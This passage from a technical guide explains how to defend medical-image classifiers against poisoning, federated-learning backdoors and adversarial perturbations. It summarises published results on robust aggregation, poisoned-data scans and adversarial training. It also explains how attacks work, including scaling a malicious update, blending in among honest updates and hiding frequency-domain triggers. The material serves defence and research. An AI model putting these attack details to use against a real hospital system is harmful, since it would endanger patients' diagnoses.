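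Despite their warnings, they conclude that both laws permit processing for health-care operations and legitimate security interests, if the hospital sets up a formal monitoring procedure and documents its reasons. This is their own interpretation, which they say is not legal advice. Their main example also concerns fake patients who make coordinated visits, a scheme that investigators could hardly detect without comparing patients. Detecting poisoned images requires such comparisons less often.

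A hospital can run the linked checks before it removes names and send the developer only the results. It can also replace each patient's ID with a code that only the hospital can reverse. The developer can then see that two images show the same patient without learning who the patient is.

Removing names causes a problem, however, because any change to the tags in a DICOM file changes the file's hash. The hospital can avoid this by hashing the pixels separately from the tags. If the software also blacks out a name printed in the picture, the pixel hash changes too, and the hospital needs to keep a list linking the old hash to the new one.

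### Training without pooling the images

Federated learning keeps the images at the hospitals, so the developer cannot run most of the checks above. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it further and returns its changes to the weights, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the cycle repeats for perhaps 50 or 100 rounds.

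The usual way to combine the updates is to average them, giving hospitals with more images more say:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the update from hospital $i$, and $p_i$ is its share of all the training images.

One dishonest hospital can plant a backdoor by stamping and relabelling some of its own images. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) gave an early demonstration on ordinary photographs and text. The attacker put 20 backdoor images in every training batch of 64, with little or no effect on the joint model's accuracy at its main task. Averaging the participants' updates dilutes the attacker's, but the attacker can multiply its update to compensate. With ten hospitals of equal size, multiplying it by ten restores its full effect. Training at the other hospitals does little to remove the backdoor, though the same study found that a backdoor faded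 faster when its trigger resembled something in the honest participants' data.

### Limiting unusual updates

Several rules for combining updates are meant to limit the damage that one participant can do. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it might send anything, whether because of malice or a broken machine.

The median rule takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, where $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. Krum compares whole updates. With $n$ hospitals, it scores each update by summing its squared distances from its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score. It needs at least $2f+3$ hospitals, or five for one attacker.

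Take a single weight and five hospitals, one of them dishonest. The four honest hospitals propose changes of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.17, which average 0.13. The attacker can send an extreme value or one that blends in:

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends −2.00 | Result if the attacker sends 0.105 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.296 | 0.125 |
| Median | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.117 | 0.118 |
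| Krum, expecting one attacker | 0.12 | 0.105 |

The extreme value reverses the average and barely affects the other rules. The value that blends in does least harm to the average, but Krum selects it because it lies close to two honest values. In a real network, an attacker could blend in this way to push millions of weights slightly in a chosen direction, round after round.

Malkani saw the same reversal in an experiment on heart-disease records from four hospitals. The attacker kept every weight in its update within one standard deviation of the honest average. The attack hardly changed accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but lowered it by 9.5 percentage points under the median rule.

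### What happened with medical images

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in a simulated federation of five hospitals adapting a pretrained model that matches images with text. Under plain averaging, the attack success rate was 99.93% on bowel-tissue slides and 100% on kidney cells, but accuracy on clean images was only 18.7% and 32.1%, respectively. The model probably gave nearly every image the same answer, which any ordinary test would expose.

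The same experiments produced a less dramatic but more worrying result with FedProx, a variant of averaging that penalizes hospitals' models for moving far from the shared one. Clean accuracy on the bowel slides was about 76%, roughly the same as without an attack, but the trigger worked 51–56% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine tissue types. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* (2024) reports a stronger attack on skin images, with over 99% success and clean accuracy above 70%.

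Neither result shows whether the median, the trimmed mean or Krum would have stopped the backdoor. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compared them, but on engine sensor data. With four participants, attack success was 94.9% under averaging, 49.8% under the median or trimmed mean (the two are identical when one of the four values is trimmed from each end) and 6.4% under Krum. Krum did well even though four participants are too few for its mathematical guarantee to apply. When two of the four attacked together to spoil the model's predictions, the median and trimmed mean did no better than averaging.

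The most informative test of these rules for combining updates on medical images measured lost accuracy but did not cover backdoors. Malkani used skin images from six real centres and made each centre the attacker in turn, with attacks that included flipping labels, reversing updates and adding noise. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points with plain averaging and by between 2.2 and 5.5 points with the more resistant rules.

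The largest centre held 53.4% of the training images, so the model would get worse even if that centre simply left. Malkani therefore also trained models without it, to separate the harm done by the attack from the harm done by losing honest data. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every diagnosis equally, however rare. All the rules gave the six centres equal weight. The last rule, centred clipping, shrinks any update that lies too far from a reference point.

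| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | Change when the largest centre leaves | Further change when it attacks instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 49.6% | −10.6 points | −8.5 points |
| Median | 44.3% | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | −9.1 | −2.3 |
| Krum | 23.2% | −7.2 | +5.7 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | −10.4 | −2.9 |

Most of the drop under the median, trimmed mean and centred clipping came from losing the centre's images. A developer who saw only the total drop might wrongly conclude that the defence had failed. Krum's figures mean little because its accuracy was poor to begin with. The absolute numbers are low partly because Malkani trained only a simple final layer on top of a fixed pretrained network, but this was true for every rule.

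Weighting updates by hospital size raised the accuracy of plain averaging to 54.8%, but it made the median unsafe. The largest hospital had more than half the total weight, so its update was always the weighted median and the other five hospitals had almost no influence. When that hospital attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. Malkani recommends either filtering the updates first and then weighting them by size, or using centred clipping with equal weights. Centred clipping looks like the better default for a small group of hospitals, since it barely reduced accuracy when every hospital was honest. However, it works by limiting the size of an update, so a backdoor that needs only a small change could still get through.

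### Why honest hospitals look like attackers

Krum did poorly on the skin images because it never chose the largest centre's update, which was always too far from the others, and not because of an attack. *FedSECA* (2024) found the same problem on federated skin images with no attacker present, where Krum scored 0.22 and averaging scored 0.77. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and mix of diseases, and each difference affects the weights differently. A rule that discounts unusual updates will therefore also discount those from a hospital with unusual patients, whose images the joint model may need most.

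The differences can be especially large in pathology. According to *ASMR* (2025), tumour tissue varies within one institution and even more across several. The paper also notes that Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, needs an estimate of how many participants are malicious. A consortium has no good way to know this number. If its estimate is too high, it discards updates from honest hospitals.

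An attacker can hide among these differences. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI*, Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026) simulated ten hospitals, four of them malicious, and built a detector that combined six measurements of each update. When the malicious hospitals multiplied their updates by 30, the detector identified them almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.98 and 1.00 on two sets of brain scans. When they instead flipped 90% of their labels, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.24. A backdoor attacker who changes a few hundred images and does not enlarge the update would probably be even harder to detect.

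Karami and colleagues stress that the joint model stayed accurate even when the detector missed the attackers. But plain averaging with no defence did about as well on the smaller dataset, which had only about 87 test images. The steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the defence works, and it would not show whether the model had a backdoor.

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and Blanck (2026) found a similar limit with software that turns MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. They mixed noise into one hospital's training images. When noise levels were low, the median's advantage over averaging was less consistent, possibly because the poisoned hospital looked like one that merely used different equipment.

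### Encrypted updates

All of these defences require the server to see each hospital's update. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, explicitly assumes a trustworthy server with full access to unencoded updates. Hospitals have good reason to refuse this access, because updates can reveal the images used to compute them. *MedLeak* describes an attack that recovers medical images and text from federated learning. The recovered data could be used for disease classification with no significant loss of performance.

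Secure aggregation protects the updates by letting the server combine them without reading any of them. In one common design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two hospitals have updates of 0.10 and 0.12 and share the number 5.31. The server receives 5.41 and −5.19, which reveal neither update but add up to the correct total of 0.22. The server can compute an average from this total, but it cannot find the median, trim the extremes or run Krum, because those methods need the individual updates. For the same reason, it cannot tell when an attacker has submitted an enormous update.

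More complex cryptography can in principle apply such rules to hidden updates. Karami and colleagues mention secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without any of them seeing the inputs, but they did not test it. Their system relies on a coordinating institution that the hospitals trust and can audit. This is reasonable for a few hospitals bound by contract, though the coordinator may be able to reconstruct patients' images. A consortium that prefers encryption has to rely more on checks inside each hospital. The hospitals can still require one another to carry out hashing, second readings and the audit of 240 images, because all three take place before there is an update to encrypt.

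## Scanning training images for signs of poisoning

An image with a hidden trigger and a correct label can pass every check of its origin, label and hash, but a scan can still catch it by examining how a network processes it. The developer first trains a trial model on the suspect images and uses it only for scanning. If the model learns a backdoor whose target diagnosis is "normal", it classifies most normal X-rays as normal because of how the lungs look, but the poisoned ones because of the trigger. Scans look for this difference in the model's features, the list of numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each image.

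Raw pixels vary too much to reliably separate poisoned images from clean ones. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried this on handwritten digits and classified 58.6% correctly. When they used features from the network's last hidden layer instead, they classified nearly 100% correctly.

### Two ways to scan the features

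Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image by how far it lies from the average of its class, measured along the direction in which the class varies most. Let $r_i$ be the features of image $i$ and $\bar r$ the average over all images with the same label. The scan subtracts $\bar r$ from every $r_i$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the results are most spread out (the top singular vector, in linear algebra). The score is

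$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A group of poisoned images with similar features spreads the class out in the group's direction, so $v$ tends to point towards the group. Suppose clean images lie near 0 along $v$, poisoned images lie near 10, and 5% of the class is poisoned. The average is then 0.5, so a typical clean image scores 0.25 and a typical poisoned image scores about 90.

The developer does this for every class, removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch. Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes. As few as 250 poisoned photographs gave an attack success rate above 90%. Triggered images fooled the new model about as rarely as they fooled one trained only on clean photographs.

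They also proved that the scan separates the two groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/c$, where $c$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on either group's spread in any direction. For this guarantee to hold, the averages must be at least about 11$\sigma$ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 77$\sigma$ apart if 0.1% is. The scan may work at shorter distances, but a few poisoned images in a very large class are harder to find.

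Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, splits each class in two. It first condenses each image's features to about ten numbers, $z_i$. An algorithm called k-means then places two centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It is looking for the split that minimises

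$$\sum_i \|z_i - m_{k(i)}\|^2$$

where $m_{k(i)}$ is the centre of the group that contains image $i$.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups even if the class is clean, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which splits are suspicious. The quickest rule compares the sizes of the two groups. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes often split roughly in half, and 70/30 at worst, while the poisoned images usually formed a group of their own.

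A slower but more reliable rule is to train another model without the suspect group and have it classify that group's images. If an attacker relabelled pneumonia X-rays as "normal", the new model should classify them as pneumonia. For each group, Chen and colleagues divided the number of images classified under their training label by the number classified under the most common other label. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5. This rule is little use against clean-label poisoning, because those images are correctly labelled.

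### A test on chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Suresh Tamang tested both scans on PneumoniaMNIST and, for comparison, CIFAR-10. PneumoniaMNIST is a public dataset with 4,708 training X-rays, labelled normal or pneumonia and shrunk to 28×28 pixels. Tamang poisoned images by stamping a white 3×3 square near one corner and relabelling them as the target class, which was "normal" for the X-rays. The poisoning rates were 0, 1, 5 and 10%, and each experiment ran five times with different random seeds. Tamang treated a group as suspicious only if it held at most 35% of its class.

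| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Poisoned images caught by clustering | Spectral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28.0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
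| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, only about 47 X-rays were poisoned. The trigger's measured success rate was 2.9% without any poisoning. Accuracy on clean images was 86.9% with 1% poisoning and 86.6% with none, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. Clustering found almost every poisoned X-ray.

The falling spectral AUROC on the X-rays understates how well the scan worked. Tamang converted each score to a rank within its class before pooling the classes, so the most unusual images in a clean class ranked as high as the most unusual images in the poisoned class. After this conversion, even a scan that ranked every poisoned X-ray above every clean one in the target class could reach only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates. The measured values almost equal these limits, so the scan must have put nearly all the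 poisoned X-rays at the top of their class. A developer should therefore inspect the scores class by class.

Tamang also combined the two scans. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the X-rays, but clustering alone did about as well. In one run at 5% poisoning, Tamang treated an image as poisoned only if clustering flagged it and its spectral score was in the top 10% of its class. This rule caught 61.7% of the poisoned X-rays, while clustering alone caught 100%. The rule could not have caught many more, because it considered only the top 10% of the class and 16% of the class was poisoned.

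On clean X-rays, clustering raised no false alarms in any of the five runs. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised none in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two, about 3% of the set each time. Tamang could not explain the difference. Each class has 5,000 images, so a single class splitting by chance about 65/35 in one run and 70/30 in the other would account for the counts. Repeating the scan with several seeds is an easy precaution, since images flagged in only one run are less suspect.

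These results come from easy conditions. The 3×3 square covers over 1% of a 28×28 image, the same share as a 24×24 square in a 224×224 image. Tamang used a small network trained from scratch and did not test attacks designed to evade the scans.

### Rare and common diagnoses

Clustering caught nothing on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang's proposed explanation is the 35% limit. Let $p$ be the poisoning rate and $q$ the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. If the attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them, the target class grows to $q+p$, and its poisoned share is

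$$c = \frac{p}{q+p}$$

On CIFAR-10, $q$ is 10%, so a 10% poisoning rate means half of the target class is poisoned. If k-means separates the poisoned half from the clean half, neither group is small enough to flag.

The same formula gives the poisoning rate at which an attack crosses the limit:

$$\frac{p}{q+p} > 0.35 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{0.35}{0.65}\,q \approx 0.54\,q$$

For a diagnosis that makes up 1% of the data, the attacker needs to poison about 0.54% of the whole set. In a collection of 20,000 images with 200 genuine cases, that is only 108 images. If the attacker poisons more than about 1.86% of the set, the genuine cases become the small group, and the scan flags them instead of the poisoned images.

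This calculation assumes that k-means separates poisoned from clean images. It nearly did on the X-rays, where clustering at 10% poisoning flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images and no clean ones. Tamang did not check how k-means had divided the class on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. Clustering flagged no images there in any of the five runs, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

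The spectral scan has no 35% limit, and Tamang did not explain why it failed. It may have failed because the clean and poisoned images were about equally far from the class average. In the earlier example, with clean images at 0 and poisoned ones at 10, a half-poisoned class has an average of 5. Both groups then score 25, so the scan cannot separate them. Raising the 35% limit would not fix this. A developer worried about a rare diagnosis should examine both groups in that class, whatever their sizes, and classify each with a model trained without that group.

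Among images labelled with a common diagnosis, by contrast, the poisoned ones may be too few to form a group. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, relabelled handwritten digits as the largest class in the set. Clustering caught 61.8% of the poisoned digits when that class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. K-means works by reducing the total distance between images and their cluster centres, and splitting a widely spread group of ordinary images can reduce that distance more than isolating a handful of poisoned ones.

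An attacker who wants the classifier to miss pneumonia will usually target "normal", often the largest class. Scanning each hospital's images separately helps, as it does with audits. If 72% of the images in the earlier pool of a million are normal, one hospital's 250 poisoned images make up 0.035% of the pool's normal class but 1.7% of that hospital's. Even 1.7% is less than half the smallest share Tamang tested.

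Lin and colleagues avoid the issue of group size by judging each image separately. They add random noise $\eta_j$ to the image $J$ times and measure the largest change in any of the trial model's probabilities $P$:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big\|P(x)-P(x+\eta_j)\big\|_\infty$$

Another test adds noise and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. They change less for a poisoned image than for a clean one because the trigger tends to dominate the prediction. On CIFAR-10, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, this test detected every image stamped with a patch, while clustering detected 39.2% and the spectral scan 29.7%. Against nine other attacks, it detected between 52% and 80% of poisoned images. It also flagged between 3% and 25% of clean images, compared with about 6% expected from the theory behind the threshold. The test needs a small set of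 images known to be clean, and the same thresholds may not work on X-rays.

### Triggers spread across the whole image

In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) designed a trigger for medical images that has no patch to find. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The phases hold most of the information about shapes.

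FIBA takes an unrelated photograph as the trigger and blends its low-frequency amplitudes into the medical image:

$$A_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,A_{\text{image}} + b\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

The high-frequency amplitudes and all the phases stay the same, and the inverse transform turns the result back into an image. The lesion keeps its shape, and only the overall shading changes slightly. In the skin-image experiment, $b$ was 0.15 and the blend covered 4% of the frequencies.

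Feng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in a collection of 25,331 skin photographs covering eight diagnoses. The trigger produced the target diagnosis, actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of skin), 99.5% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% without an attack. At first, blending in other photographs also set off the backdoor 83% of the time. They cut this to 7% by adding correctly labelled images blended with other photographs.

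They did not test spectral signatures or activation clustering. Both scans examine features, so an invisible trigger would not necessarily defeat them, but the 10% poisoning rate could. Even if all eight diagnoses were equally common, poisoned images would make up 44% of the target class, which is above Tamang's limit.

Other scans examine an image's frequencies. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports that many older triggers leave unusual high-frequency patterns, and that a detector based on these patterns caught 98.5% of those triggers on average. It also shows how to design a trigger without such patterns. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes a trigger that evades a frequency detector because it is unlike the examples used to train the detector. Activation clustering remained a strong defence in those experiments.

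FIBA is difficult for such scans to detect because it alters low frequencies, which clean networks also rely on. The detector in *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) still caught 90.15% of FIBA images, but it wrongly flagged 5.31% of clean ones. If those rates held for a set of 100,000 images, 1,000 of them poisoned, the detector would flag about 900 poisoned images and 5,250 clean ones, so someone would have to review roughly seven images for each poisoned one found.

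### Poison with correct labels

Scans are most needed against clean-label poisoning, where the older methods are weakest. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned but with labels that looked correct. The researchers ran the scan only on the poisoned class and let it remove 135 images, but in most tests it removed none of the poisoned ones. Lin and colleagues tested spectral signatures and clustering against a newer clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures caught 8.3% of the poisoned images, and clustering caught 3.6%.

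Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, added a second opinion from an independent model. They used CLIP, a public model that has learned to match pictures with captions and can therefore classify an image by choosing the best-fitting class name. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they calculate the same score from CLIP and from the trial model:

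$$S = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

A high score from CLIP suggests that the label is wrong. For example, if CLIP gives the label "normal" a probability of 5%, the score is 3.0. A very low score from the trial model, after only five passes through the data, suggests that the image was suspiciously easy to learn, perhaps because of a trigger. If the trial model gives the label a probability of 99.9%, the score is 0.001.

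The method flags the 10% of images with the highest CLIP scores and the 10% with the lowest trial-model scores, so it flags between 10% and 20% of any dataset, even a clean one. Xu and colleagues use the flags to repair the model, not as proof that any individual image is poisoned. They train the model further on the images that look safest, and they shift its predictions on the flagged images away from the given labels and closer to CLIP's. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, three of them clean-label, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. Attacks designed to evade the method succeeded at most 2.4% of the time.

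The method depends on CLIP having learned useful features for the type of image being scanned. CLIP classified only 13.4% of house-number photographs correctly, with ten possible answers, and one backdoor still had an attack success rate of 100% on that dataset. None of the 17 datasets in the test was medical. A hospital would probably need a model trained on medical images and reports, and would have to check that model for backdoors too. *BAPLe++* (2026) examines backdoors in medical foundation models trained through prompts, and a scan of image features may miss these backdoors.

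### What to do with flagged images

Flagged images need a closer look. Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the images in a suspicious group and laying them out in a mosaic, or averaging them into one picture, to reveal a repeated stamp. Neither method reveals FIBA's faint shading, so the developer should also compare each flagged file with the original in the PACS.

The provenance record helps explain why the group exists. Images from the same scanner may just look different from the rest, but images from many scanners that passed through one analyst's account are more worrying. A second doctor should also check the labels.

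Deleting everything the scan flags is risky because genuine rare cases, such as X-rays of children, of patients with implants, or of an uncommon form of the disease, also look unusual. The risk is greater with the original spectral method, which removes from every class one and a half times as many images as the defender thinks an attacker could have added. A developer who plans for 250 poisoned images would remove 375 from each diagnosis, and any diagnosis with 375 or fewer would lose all its images.

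The test that classifies a group of images with a model trained without them can fail in the same way. A model trained without examples of an uncommon form of pneumonia may classify it as normal, which makes correctly labelled images look mislabelled. A specialist should review images of a rare diagnosis before anyone removes them.

Setting flagged images aside is safer than deleting them. If the original in the PACS differs from the training copy, the developer can restore the original and keep the case. If only the label is wrong, correcting it may be better than discarding the image, because the model then learns that the trigger does not indicate the target diagnosis. Chen and colleagues repaired a digit classifier this way with 14 passes over the corrected images, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset to retrain from scratch. Error rates on the ten digits fell from 31–35% to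 1.6% or less. For a diagnostic model, retraining from scratch is still the cautious choice, since the poison may have had effects that nobody tested for.

### Training that limits the influence of a few images

Some methods defend the model during training, so the developer does not have to identify every poisoned image first. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) summarises several that rely on how quickly networks learn triggers. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest early in training, then trains the model to unlearn their labels. Progressive isolation repeats the sorting so that it catches fewer clean images by mistake.

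In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, anti-backdoor learning cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 43.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. It nearly eliminated the backdoor that used a patch (1.1% success) but did little against one that slightly warped the image (81.2%). Progressive isolation cut the average success rate to 20.3% with no loss of accuracy. The loss on an easy, typical X-ray can also fall quickly, so a fast drop alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

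Another approach limits how much any one image can change the model. Before each training step, the software calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for every image and shortens any that exceed a length $C$:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

One form of differential privacy adds random noise to the summed model updates during training. Researchers developed it to stop models from memorising individual patients. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a backdoor's success rate in federated training fell from 89.2% to 70.1%, 58.7% and then 37.8% as the privacy noise increased.

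The limit restricts how much each image can change the weights, but a backdoor comes from many images that change them in the same direction. If 250 poisoned images share a trigger, their combined effect can be 250 times the limit. A limit strict enough to stop them would also weaken what the model learns from 250 genuine cases of a rare disease. Developers who use these methods should check accuracy separately for each diagnosis, because a large loss on the rarest ones may barely change the average.

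## Training a classifier to withstand altered images

Cleaning the training set does nothing against evasion attacks, which also work on honestly trained models. The main defence against them is adversarial training. At each step, the developer's software attacks the model as it currently stands, then trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. In the notation used earlier, the aim is

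$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training images. The inner part is the evasion attack's formula from the first section. The outer part is the developer's problem: find weights that keep the loss low even on the worst altered images. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a neural network, so the software approximates the inner one with PGD and the outer one with ordinary training.

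### One training step

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, used a typical set-up on skin photographs, with a budget of 2/255. One step of their training goes as follows:

1. The software takes 32 photographs with their labels and freezes the model's weights.
2. It alters the photographs with ten steps of PGD, each of which needs a fresh gradient and has a step size of 1/255.
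3. It keeps the altered photographs fixed and adjusts the weights so that the loss on them falls.
4. It throws the altered photographs away, because the model has changed and the next attack has to start afresh.

Ordinary training calculates one gradient per batch and this version calculates eleven, so it takes roughly eleven times as long.

The linear classifier from the first section gave a sick patient's X-ray a score of 2.0, for a loss of 0.13. An attack with a budget of 2/255 lowered the score to −1.9 and raised the loss to 2.07. Training on the clean X-ray would hardly change the weights, since the classifier already gets it right. The extra work of altering the X-ray makes its effect on the weights about seven times as large.

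The attacker's shift equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so making any weight larger in size increases the shift. Suppose one pixel is on average 1/255 brighter in sick patients. That difference helps an ordinary classifier a little. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 2/255 can reverse it, so adversarial training drives that pixel's weight towards zero and leaves the classifier relying on patterns with stronger contrast. But some faint patterns are real signs of disease, and a classifier that ignores them will do worse on clean images.

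### Budget, attack steps and weighting

Training with a larger $\varepsilon$ protects against stronger attacks but makes the classifier less able to use faint evidence. In medical images, $\varepsilon$ can exceed the contrast of the finding itself. If a shadow on the lung is only 6/255 brighter than the tissue around it, an attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ can erase it, and training then penalises the model for failing to detect a shadow that is no longer in the image. The contrast of the faintest finding the classifier must detect is therefore a sensible upper limit for $\varepsilon$.

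How visible a change is to people is a poor guide for setting the budget. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), a doctor looked for noise in altered tissue images and began to detect it at 0.13 for attacks on one network and 0.19 for attacks on another, or about 33 and 48 brightness steps out of 255. The test had one observer and used versions of three images, but it suggests that a budget can be far too large for training even when the change is too small for a person to notice.

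Training is faster with fewer attack steps. Dong and colleagues took 0.6 seconds to alter a set of retinal photographs with the one-step fast gradient sign method and 22.6 seconds with 20 steps of PGD. However, a model trained against a single large step may learn to make that step ineffective while remaining vulnerable to attacks that use many small ones. Medical training sets are often small enough to make ten steps practical, though large three-dimensional scans may take too long.

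The basic method trains only on altered images. A developer can instead mix clean and altered ones, as *SafeMed-R1* (2025) does for a model that answers questions about medical images. TRADES, a widely used variant, gives each kind its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x)\,\|\,P_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

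The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, $P_\theta$ is the model's list of probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the clean one. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 on the clean X-ray and 0.6 on the altered one, KL is 0.23. With $\beta$ at 6, a common setting, the penalty is 1.36, much larger than the clean loss of 0.11. With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty is only 0.23.

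TRADES suits a developer who wants to limit the loss of clean accuracy, because lowering $\beta$ reduces that loss. The second term also needs no diagnosis, so a hospital could apply it to unlabelled images. Its weakness is that it measures only whether the predictions before and after the attack agree, so a pneumonia that the model misses both times adds nothing to it.

### Results on retinas, skin and chest X-rays

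Dong and colleagues built a benchmark that compares five versions of adversarial training on the same data, all trained with a budget of 8/255. The table shows results for two of these versions on tasks with two possible answers. The retinal model was trained on 960 photographs and the skin model on 2,000. Both models used ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network (one that slides small pattern detectors across the image).

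| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD at 2/255 | Robust accuracy, PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Ordinary | 71.3% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Retina | Adversarial (PGD) | 58.8% | 55.8% | 43.3% |
| Retina | TRADES | 62.1% | 55.8% | 25.8% |
| Skin | Ordinary | 64.9% | 22.8% | 12.8% |
| Skin | Adversarial (PGD) | 61.2% | 55.6% | 35.1% |
| Skin | TRADES | 62.3% | 52.9% | 21.5% |

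The gain over ordinary training is large, but at 8/255 the highest accuracy among the five methods was only 49.2% on the retinal task and 38.0% on the skin task. A program that ignored the photograph and always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time under any attack. The five methods also have low accuracy on unaltered images. Finlayson and colleagues reached 91.0% on retinal photographs with ordinary training, though on a different dataset. The benchmark is therefore more useful for ranking methods than for predicting how a finished product would perform.

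Even the ranking of TRADES and PGD training depends on the network. On ResNet-18, TRADES had 3.3 points higher clean accuracy on retinal images than PGD training, but 17.5 points lower robust accuracy at 8/255. On a much larger network that sorted retinal disease into four grades, TRADES was slightly better on both measures, with 58.5% clean and 46.0% robust accuracy against 57.9% and 45.7% for PGD training. Ordinary training gave 63.7% clean and 0% robust accuracy. A developer has to try both methods on the intended network and data.

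Dong and colleagues trained on 8,000 chest X-rays covering 14 diseases and measured AUROC. An AUROC below 0.5 means the attack has made sick patients score lower than healthy ones.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.304 |
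| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.626 | 0.531 | 0.355 |

The classifier trained at 8/255 was usable only against attacks of one or two brightness steps. Against attacks of 4/255, its scores were barely better than chance. A buyer therefore cannot use the training budget in a product's description to judge what size of attack the product can withstand.

### Network design and size

Neethunath and colleagues compared five networks on 3,297 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. They trained with a budget of 2/255 and attacked with 4/255, using two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite.

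| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 0% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 0% | 7.4% |
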